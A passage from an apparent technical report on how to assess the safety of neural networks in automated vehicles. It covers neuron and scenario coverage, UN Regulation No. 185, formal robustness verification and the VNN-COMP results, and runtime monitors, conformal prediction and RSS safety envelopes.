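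*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code in every network it examined. Replacing the trained parameters with random ones would not change code coverage, because the program would run the same lines. A stopping rule based on code coverage therefore gives an assessor almost no information about a pedestrian detector, since an untrained detector would also satisfy it.

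### Counting neurons instead

*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. The tester chooses a threshold, runs the test inputs and records every neuron's output, scaled between 0 and 1. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds the threshold for at least one input. Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons covered.

In an invented example, a layer has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5. The first image produces outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the second produces 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Only the first and third neurons exceed 0.5, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0.25, the second neuron also counts, and coverage rises to 75% on the same two images.

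Full neuron coverage is at least harder to reach than full code coverage. The ten inputs that ran all the code covered less than 34% of the neurons in each network. Pei and colleagues also used neuron coverage to generate tests. They altered images to make several networks trained for the same task disagree, while also activating neurons that earlier tests had left inactive. If two networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so finding the error doesn't require a human label. The search found thousands of errors.

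Other researchers soon made the count finer. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, splits this range into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. With ten sections per neuron, the four-neuron layer has 40 items to cover instead of four. *DeepGauge* counts outputs outside the training range separately, because they may indicate unfamiliar inputs. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2019) instead measures how far the whole pattern of neuron outputs for each test input differs from the patterns seen in training, then checks whether the test set spans the range from familiar to surprising inputs.

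Unlike a branch in code, a neuron has no agreed meaning. A developer cannot tell from an inactive neuron whether the tests omit a kind of pedestrian, or which kind. The case for neuron coverage therefore depends on whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found no strong correlation between a natural-image test set's coverage and the number of errors it exposed. Adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, but natural images were sparse there. The researchers concluded that earlier successes probably came from searching for adversarial examples rather than from coverage. This explanation may apply to *DeepXplore*, which searched for disagreement and coverage at the same time. The experiments were preliminary, as the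 researchers acknowledged.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards the activation of more neurons to existing algorithms for generating adversarial examples, then compared tests generated with stronger and weaker rewards. Higher coverage was associated with fewer errors found, less natural images and less balance among the network's answers. A developer who used neuron coverage as a target could therefore end up with worse tests.

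Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 100 networks, rather than test sets, across 25 measures and stated the result in their title, *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. These studies mostly concern adversarial changes to images, so neuron coverage may still be useful for debugging. But they give an assessor good reason not to accept it as evidence that a developer has tested enough.

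### Scenarios

Vehicle engineers have mostly assessed coverage by the situations a vehicle meets, rather than by what happens inside the network. A scenario describes how such a situation develops over time, so it can represent a woman walking steadily across a road, which a single test image cannot.

PEGASUS, a German project of car makers, suppliers, certification bodies and research institutes, organised this work around three levels of detail, as Kuwajima and colleagues describe. Experts first write a functional scenario in ordinary language. They then identify its parameters, with a distribution for each, to make a logical scenario. Choosing one value for every parameter gives a concrete scenario that a simulator can run. For a car cutting in on a motorway, the levels might look like this:

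| Level | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car from the next lane moves in front of the automated vehicle |
| Logical | Automated vehicle at 80–130 km/h; gap of 5–60 metres; other car 0–50 km/h slower |
| Concrete | Automated vehicle at 110 km/h; gap of 12 metres; other car 20 km/h slower |

When another car cuts in ahead at a lower speed, an automated vehicle that avoids a collision by braking must slow to that car's speed before the gap closes. This takes a deceleration of at least v²/2d, where v is the speed difference and d is the gap. With a difference of 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second) and a gap of 12 metres, the vehicle needs about 1.3 m/s², which is gentle braking. With a difference of 50 km/h and the same gap, it needs 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road even if it brakes instantly. A developer who reports having tested cut-ins may have tested either case,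 so the report means little without the speed difference and the gap.

A developer can choose those values in several ways. A grid of ten values for each of the three parameters requires 1,000 runs, and with six parameters it requires a million. Random sampling from the distributions avoids this growth and shows how often trouble would occur on the road, but it usually misses rare cases. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 10,000 cut-ins, 1,000 random runs have only about a 10% chance of including it. The developer also has to sample related parameters together, or the simulator will combine dense fog with the speeds people drive in sunshine.

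A third option is to search for near-collisions, using the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario. This finds more failures per run, but the share of runs that fail no longer estimates how often failures would happen on the road, unless the developer corrects for the oversampling of dangerous scenarios. Every method also depends on a simulator that behaves enough like the road. PEGASUS assigned routine scenarios to simulation and critical ones to test tracks.

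ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, sets out a general process for scenario-based evaluation. Developers look for foreseeable critical scenarios by considering what can disturb the driving task: limits of perception, the behaviour of other traffic, or disturbances to the vehicle's own motion. A summary by BSI, the British standards body, *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, gives the standard's scope as limited-access highways, where pedestrians should be rare. A robotaxi developer can therefore use the method but cannot claim that following the standard ensures adequate coverage of city streets. VVM (2023), a German project that followed PEGASUS, covers urban traffic. Its method includes an argument that the scenarios cover both the ODD and the conditions that the vehicle actually meets.

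A companion standard, ISO 34505, deals with turning scenarios into test cases. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles* lists coverage of system requirements, the ODD and test criteria among its topics. The same tests can cover one of these well and another poorly. A set of scenarios might include every weather condition in the ODD but never require the vehicle to yield to a cyclist. Developers can also calculate how much of the driving time in recorded drives fits their scenario categories. Even if 98% fits, the danger may lie in the other 2% or in events that the recordings do not contain.

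### The arithmetic of combinations

Suppose an operational design domain (ODD) has ten attributes, such as weather, lighting and road type, with five values each. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If each took one minute to simulate, a single computer would need more than 18 years to run them all.

Pairwise coverage instead requires every pair of values from different attributes to appear in at least one test, so rain must appear with night, rain with a roundabout, night with a roundabout, and so on. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 in total. One test contains 45 of them, so the developer needs at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests. Exactly 25 is achievable only for up to six attributes, but a few dozen tests are enough for ten, compared with 9.8 million to cover every combination.

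Pairwise tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a detector missing people in dark clothes, at night, on a wet road. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and each test contains 120, so 40 tests can cover at most 4,800 of them, or 32%. This may be tolerable for ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found no failure in the systems it studied that needed more than six conditions, and most needed far fewer. It isn't clear that this holds for a network, whose output can depend on thousands of pixels at once.

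One test per pair is also too few for a learned component. A conventional fault that occurs whenever two values meet will appear the first time a test combines them. The invented detector from the DENSO table missed 35% of pedestrians on rainy nights, so it would pass a single test of that pair 65% of the time. To be 95% confident that a detector's detection rate is above the required 85%, a developer needs 19 successes in a row, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. If every pair needs 19 tests, the minimum rises from 25 tests to 475. That number is still practical in simulation, but the calculation assumes that the 19 pedestrians are independent examples and not successive frames of one person.

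Kuwajima and colleagues cite quantitative projection coverage as a response to the combinatorial explosion. The tester chooses how many attributes to combine and gives each combination a weight, which is the minimum number of examples it must have. Rainy nights with pedestrians might need 300 examples, and sunny mornings on an empty road only 20. Such weights seem more sensible than treating every combination alike, but they require a judgment about which people deserve the most tests, and two companies may well judge differently.

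Weighting cannot make up for an attribute that is missing from the list. If Uber's list had left out pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, the company could have reported 100% pairwise coverage without ever testing the situation that killed Elaine Herzberg.

### Coverage in UN Regulation No. 185

Coverage is about to become part of vehicle approval. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

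*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells coverage tools, quotes the regulation's paragraphs on coverage. Under paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), manufacturers must explain how they select scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests. Paragraph 8.3.1.4(g) makes reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions a criterion for a robust safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use.

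These paragraphs seem to mean that a manufacturer cannot rely on a mileage total without showing which conditions the miles covered. Foretellix goes further and concludes from them that miles driven are not evidence. This seems too strong, since real-world testing is one of the three sources that assessors combine.

None of the quoted paragraphs sets a percentage or prescribes a metric, which fits the regulation as a whole. According to the meeting reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes a European precedent, in which manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and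 may use qualitative or quantitative metrics if they can justify them.

This freedom is defensible because a motorway lorry and a campus shuttle face different dangers, and a fixed list of attributes would be too long for one and too short for the other. Regulators also have no proven metric to prescribe. If they had chosen neuron coverage in 2018, manufacturers might have spent years raising a score that later studies linked to worse tests. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for explaining paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, would have assessors consider the operating environment, the vehicle's driving competencies, types of scenario and compliance with road rules. A single percentage would hide differences in coverage among these four, and according to a footnote, none of them is sufficient alone.

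However, the manufacturer chooses the attributes, the metric and the target. One company might report covering 92% of all three-way combinations across ten attributes, and another 100% of pairs across four. The second figure is higher, but the first company has probably tested far more. Letting companies define their own measure makes it hard to meet RAND's requirement that a safety measure be non-manipulatable.

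An approval authority can reject a weak definition, but some may be stricter than others. The regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country can affect roads in others. Common guidance could narrow the differences, but a proposed introduction, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would state that its examples are not compulsory and that assessors must judge each safety case on its own merits. In another proposal, the European Commission encourages manufacturers to justify how many scenarios they choose but removes references to statistical methods for sample sizes. That looks like a mistake, because the number of successes needed to support a stated detection rate is the same for every vehicle, even though the right attributes vary.

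The assessment rules are also unfinished. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement.

It seems right not to set a required coverage percentage for now, but there should be rules for how manufacturers calculate and report coverage. Regulators could require every manufacturer to start from the same taxonomy of conditions, such as ISO 34503, explain each attribute it drops, and publish the number of tests per combination of conditions. Two companies would still report different figures, but outsiders could see why.

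Assessors can also check the figures by running their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission's proposal *ADS* (2026) would let them draw on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case when choosing these tests. If the vehicle fails in a combination that the manufacturer counted as covered, the result is evidence about the metric as well as the vehicle.

### Coverage against the four questions

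For ordinary code, two assessors who measure coverage with the same program, tests and tool should get the same value. Coverage predicts faults only weakly, and presumably predicts harm even more weakly. Both aviation and the car industry have long used it officially. Aviation has an agreed threshold, since developers must cover every item or account for the gap, while the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, sets no percentage.

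Neuron coverage does not meet most of the requirements for a coverage measure. Assessors have to agree on an activation threshold to get the same value, most of the evidence suggests that it does not help find faults, and nobody has established how much coverage is enough. None of the four items the Commission proposes is measured inside a network.

Scenario coverage will soon be used officially if Regulation No. 185 takes effect as drafted. Two assessors given the manufacturer's list of scenarios and counting rule can reproduce a coverage value, but they would probably not draw up the same list themselves. There is no common threshold. Showing that vehicles with higher coverage injure fewer people would require comparable figures from companies, and the draft does not oblige companies to report them.

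## Robustness and mathematical proof

Tests reach only a finite number of inputs, no matter how a developer measures coverage. But a frozen network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can sometimes prove how it will behave on every input in a range. They most often try to prove robustness, which requires a more exact definition than "small changes do no harm".

### Local robustness and adversarial examples

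An image x′ is within distance ε of an image x, such as a picture of a pedestrian, if no pixel value differs between them by more than ε. A classifier is locally robust at x if it gives the correct label for every x′ within that distance. A model that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, is locally robust at x if its output for every such x′ stays within δ of its output for x. An adversarial example is an x′ within distance ε that violates the relevant condition.

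Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move by one step. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Testers therefore search for adversarial examples instead of trying every variant. They use the network's parameters to work out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the error, change the values slightly in those directions, and repeat. A successful search shows that the network is not robust at x, but a failed search may have missed an adversarial example.

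An attacker changes an image deliberately to cause an error, whereas rain, glare and dirt on a lens change it by chance. A failure that occurs in one foggy image out of a million may be tolerable, but not if an attacker can find that image and reproduce it every day. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a sticker that makes a network classify the vehicle it is stuck to as empty road. They rate this risk as high even though the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. Kuwajima and colleagues note that adversarial examples tend to work on more than one model, so attackers may not need the car maker's model.

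Natural changes to an image are much larger than adversarial ones, though they aren't designed to cause errors. Nightfall alters almost every pixel by far more than a few brightness levels, so proving that a system is robust to slight noise doesn't establish anything about how it drives at night.

### How verifiers compute bounds

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the output. It tries either to prove the claim or to find a counterexample. In a small invented network, the input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and two neurons compute

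h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(2 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the claim is that y stays below 2.2.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, gives a range for each neuron separately. Here h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1, so y must lie between 1.7 and 2.3. This range is too wide to prove the claim, although the claim is true. Both neurons are positive over the whole input range, so y = (2x − 1) + (2 − x) = x + 1, which runs from 1.9 to 2.1. The upper bound of 2.3 is too high because it adds the highest h₁, which occurs at x = 1.1, to the highest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.9, and no single input produces both.

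One remedy is to split the input range. With two halves, the interval method gives an upper bound of exactly 2.2, but the proof needs a bound below 2.2. With quarters, the upper bound falls to 2.15 and the proof succeeds. Another remedy is to keep each neuron as a formula in x, so that the rise in h₁ and the fall in h₂ partly cancel. The CROWN family of verifiers does this, and in this example it finds the exact range without splitting.

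The calculation gets harder when a neuron may be either on or off. If x runs from 0 to 1, then 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, and h₁ is zero when x is below 0.5. An exact search treats the two cases separately. The output y is 2 − x when x is below 0.5 and x + 1 when it is above, so both cases give values from 1.5 to 2. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, searches this way but splits a neuron into cases only when it has to. This matters because 300 undecided neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

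CROWN avoids the cases by enclosing the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. The upper line gives h₁ ≤ x, so y ≤ x + (2 − x) = 2. The lower line can be α(2x − 1) for any α from 0 to 1. Setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 2 − x, which can be as low as 1. Setting α = ½ gives y ≥ (x − ½) + (2 − x) = 1.5, which is the exact minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

| Method | x from 0.9 to 1.1 | x from 0 to 1 |
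|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1 to 3 |
| Straight lines, α = 0 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1 to 2 |
| Straight lines, α = ½ | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Exact range | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.5 to 2 |

In networks with many layers, the straight-line approximations are rarely exact, and the error accumulates from layer to layer. The leading tools therefore combine the two approaches, starting with bounds that are quick to compute and splitting into cases only where those bounds are too loose. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown", which an assessor should not read as a failure of the network.

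### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

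Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. Verifying a property originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Results on road images are mixed. One set of problems uses traffic-sign classifiers, the best of which is right on 96% of German test signs. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 problems, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. It did much better with an object detector, proving the required property in 66 of 72 problems. But the proposers had replaced the main part of that detector with a much smaller network and reduced its images to 52 by 52 pixels. The property also required only that at least one box still locate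 the object.

A network's number of parameters does not reliably predict whether a verifier can handle it. The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them let only a single pixel change, so the range of inputs was tiny. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each but use more complicated arithmetic, and α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties.

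Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained this way. "Proved robust" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no change within ε alters the label.

| Images and ε | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
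| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained for the larger range is 26 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. A car maker that accepted a similar loss of accuracy to protect against faint noise could easily make its cars more dangerous.

The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. One set of 60 problems includes counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while a simple baseline tool using the standard search found none. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but processors round their results. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term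 goal of having tools output proofs that others can check, and an assessor would have good reason to insist on such proofs.

### From pixels to pedestrians

The main objection to these proofs is that each covers only the neighbourhood of one image, not pedestrians in general. Suppose a man in a dark coat stands in front of a pale wall and moves sideways by the width of one pixel. At the edge of his coat, pixel values may jump from 30 to 200. That change of 170 is over twenty times the largest range in the table above, so the proof does not cover the new image. An image of a different pedestrian would differ even more. A figure such as "66% proved robust" also applies only to the test images.

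A proof that the output doesn't change under slight noise can hold even when the output is wrong. If the detector misses the man in the original image, the proof guarantees that it will also miss him in slightly noisy versions of that image.

Researchers have responded by proving properties over physical changes. Instead of letting every pixel vary independently, they describe a change such as brightness or camera angle with one or two numbers and let those vary. Three sets of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 show how far this has got:

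- For small movements of an indoor camera, the best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. The movements are minute, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.
- For handwritten digits slanted by an image-generating network, six tools settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.
- For generated camera images of a car at a chosen distance ahead, the claim was that a network estimates the distance correctly to within a margin. The best tools proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12.

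The last of these is closest to what an engineer working on automated driving needs, because a wrong distance can cause a crash. But a proof that relies on a generator covers only the images the generator can produce, so it excludes cars with bicycle racks if the generator never produces them.

### Proving steering between the test cases

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied this idea to end-to-end steering in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They used one highway and one urban arterial road in CARLA, a driving simulator. For each road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, and even the smallest has 17 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. They learned to imitate larger networks of about 107,000 neurons, similar to PilotNet, a steering network from 2016. The researchers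 did not verify these larger networks because computing bounds takes more computation as network size grows.

At regular points along each route, the simulator produced a clear image and an image of the same view in, say, fog. The researchers blended them:

x(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1.

The verifier then has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering in each.

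The steering tolerance is based on the widths of the lane and the car. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, which leaves 0.67 metres on each side. At 20 mph (32 km/h), a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up that space if it lasts 1.85 seconds. A network is certified if a condition such as fog, whatever its strength at each point, cannot shift the network's average steering along the route by more than this angle.

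The average is a sum of separate terms, so the verifier can find the worst case at each of the arterial route's 133 points and average the results. This takes 133 × 16 = 2,128 short calculations, which run in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Trying every combination of ten strengths at each point would take 10¹³³ trials.

The researchers also drove every case in the simulator. Leaving out clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition, there are 12 cases to compare:

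| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear images only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
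| Arterial, all conditions | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

The certificate matches the driving in 10 of the 12 cases. All six highway cases match, but the researchers had set the 1.85 seconds based on when cars began to leave the lane on that highway. The arterial road is therefore the fairer test, and four of its six cases match. In the other two, the researchers found patterns of fog and darkness, varying from point to point, that push the steering about 20% past the tolerance, so the refusals were correct under the definition, though such patterns would never occur during a lap in uniform fog.

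The paper's title refers to the arterial network trained on clear images only. At full strength, fog shifted its steering by only 69% of the tolerance and low sun by 37%, so a check at full strength alone would have passed both. At intermediate strengths, the shift reached 101% and 187%. Ghalan and colleagues think this explains why the car left its lane in both conditions. It doesn't fully explain it, because the car left its lane in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated shift was within tolerance. The criterion seems incomplete, perhaps because the calculation ignores that this network already strayed by up to 0.42 metres in clear weather. Nobody has yet tested the car in the intermediate conditions, and the researchers call this part of their evidence preliminary.

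The method needs two images from exactly the same camera position, so it depends on a simulator. Blending a noon image with a midnight image also doesn't produce a picture of dusk. The method doesn't cover rain, because the simulator draws it at random. The researchers had first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. The network could also react differently to real fog than to the simulator's, and then the certificate would not hold on a real road.

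Even so, the study's proof about a network relates to whether a car stays in its lane, unlike a proof about pixel noise. The study is also a step towards analysing the network and the vehicle together. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for such closed-loop problems, where the network's output affects its next input.

### Is robustness an accepted measure?

Two assessors who agree on the network, the images and ε should get the same answer, since the answer is a mathematical fact. In practice, the result they get also depends on the tool and the time limit. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN failed to solve 2,994 of 60,000 problems on the classifiers described above. Assessors might also choose different values of ε.

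There is little evidence that robustness predicts harm. The steering study compares proofs with driving, but only in a simulator, and the property it proves doesn't cover pedestrians. The competition results don't link injuries to the share of images proved robust.

There is no agreed threshold either. The steering study shows how engineers can derive one from lane width, but a pedestrian detector has no comparable geometry for setting ε.

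Pavlitska and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800, the American standard UL 4600 and the EU's AI Act, but not ISO 26262, among the official documents that address robustness. By their summary, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends robustness testing, which is less demanding than proof. Aviation may adopt proof sooner. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, gave VNN-COMP three networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts, because new functions of this kind need approval from certification authorities. Seven tools solved all 62 of the Collins problems in 2026. These networks take a few hundred sensor readings as input, and engineers can state in words what the output should be. Neither is true of a camera-based pedestrian detector, so authorities will probably accept proofs for small networks like these first.

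## Uncertainty estimates, runtime monitors and redundancy

Nobody can yet prove that a camera-based detector will find every pedestrian, so developers add runtime monitors and backup systems to handle the ones it misses. A monitor needs some sign that the detector has become unreliable, and the easiest to obtain would be the detector's confidence score.

### Calibrated confidence and ensembles

A pedestrian detector assigns a confidence to each box it draws. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 900 of 1,000 boxes with 90% confidence contain a pedestrian. If only 750 do, the detector is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Suppose it also draws 3,000 boxes with 60% confidence, of which 1,740 (58%) are right. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap weighted by the number of boxes: (1,000 × 15 + 3,000 × 2) / 4,000 = 5.25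 points. This average looks moderate even though the detector is most overconfident about the boxes that a planner would trust most.

Developers can often correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's confidence scores using held-back data. But a detector may draw no box around a pedestrian it misses, which leaves no score to rescale. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether low confidence reveals the objects that a lidar detector misses. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the frame with the miss had the lower top confidence score only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. They suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores.

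Another approach is to train an ensemble, several copies of a network that start from different random parameters, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. This multiplies the computation needed, and copies trained on the same images may fail on the same inputs. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built ensembles of five for two driving models. The ensemble was slightly better than a simple geometric check of a single network at ranking dangerous plans above safe ones for one model, and slightly worse for the other.

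### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range with a guaranteed success rate. Suppose a detector estimates the distances to 99 pedestrians, and the developers know the true distances. They sort the 99 errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 1.4 metres. For the next pedestrian, they report the estimate plus or minus 1.4 metres, and this range contains the true distance with at least 90% probability. A cautious planner can then treat the pedestrian as 1.4 metres closer than the estimate.

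The guarantee requires the 100 pedestrians to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to appear in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n examples and a permitted failure rate α, developers use the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, so a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 examples. They don't need to know anything about the network's internals.

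Exchangeability fails if the examples come from summer and the car drives in winter, or if the 99 examples are successive video frames of a few people. Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in ten is out on a rainy night, the range could contain the true distance for 95% of the others and only 45% of those in the rain (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%). Like calibration, the distance range applies only to pedestrians the detector has found.

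### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can instead check whether an input resembles the training data. One method records the network's internal values on training inputs, then raises an alarm if a new input produces values far from the nearest recorded ones. Yatbaz and colleagues tried this by comparing each new frame with the 50 nearest training frames in which the detector had missed nothing. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the method correctly identified the frame with the miss 62% of the time.

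The warning also has to come in time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method that monitors the errors in a car's predictions of where other road users will go, to detect when the pattern of errors changes. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the warning, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres during each second of delay.

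Unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to errors, though, and familiar ones sometimes do. For example, a detector may find a pedestrian in a carnival costume but miss a man in ordinary clothes at a bus stop. Xiong and colleagues therefore follow an earlier survey in judging monitors by the errors they catch rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar data.

### False alarms and misses in recent tests

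*TRIM* is a monitor trained directly on a detector's mistakes. It reads summaries of the detector's internal values over four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector is missing something. Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on 6,019 lidar frames from nuScenes, a public collection of real drives. They counted road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side, and the detector missed at least one in 15% of frames. An engineer can make the monitor more sensitive, at this price:

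| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the most sensitive of these settings, the monitor would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones on the test frames, so a car that braked at every alarm would make little progress. The researchers therefore present *TRIM* as one signal among several, not as a safety mechanism by itself.

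RiskMonitor, proposed by Xiong and colleagues, estimates whether an end-to-end driving model's planned path will lead to a collision, defined as coming within a metre of where a road user actually went. It uses the model's internal representations of the planned path and of nearby road users, together with the gap between the path and each road user's predicted movement. In tests on four models with nuScenes recordings, it caught 34% to 54% of these collisions, depending on the model, with one false alarm every two minutes. It caught 71% to 84% with one false alarm every 30 seconds.

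No passenger would accept these false alarm rates, but the test is too short to measure much lower rates. The recordings total 50 minutes, and showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once an hour would take about three hours of driving, even with no alarms.

Xiong and colleagues also used the monitor to brake a simulated car. In scenarios designed to be dangerous, one model's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple rule that braked when predicted paths overlapped reduced it to 33.3%, so a learned monitor was not needed for much of the benefit. Because every scenario was dangerous, the experiment could not measure the drawbacks of braking on an ordinary drive.

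### Checkers, safety envelopes and fallbacks

The Simplex architecture, a design for using untrusted controllers, predates the common use of deep learning in cars. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how its monitor decides whether a high-performance controller without safety guarantees may act or a safe controller must take over. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses a similar division into doer, checker and fallback. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing checkers test whether a planned manoeuvre risks a collision, stays on the road and leaves a fallback possible before the manoeuvre starts.

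The checker needs a definition of a dangerous plan. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, defines one through rules such as a minimum following distance:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. With b = 6 m/s² it drops to 22 metres, so changing the developer's assumption about the rear car's braking almost halves the envelope. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models must consider,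 but it leaves the values to developers.

RSS can only keep a safe distance from road users the car has detected. Some experiments avoid this difficulty. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the rule-based fallback controller gets every road user's true position from the simulator, which is information no real car has.

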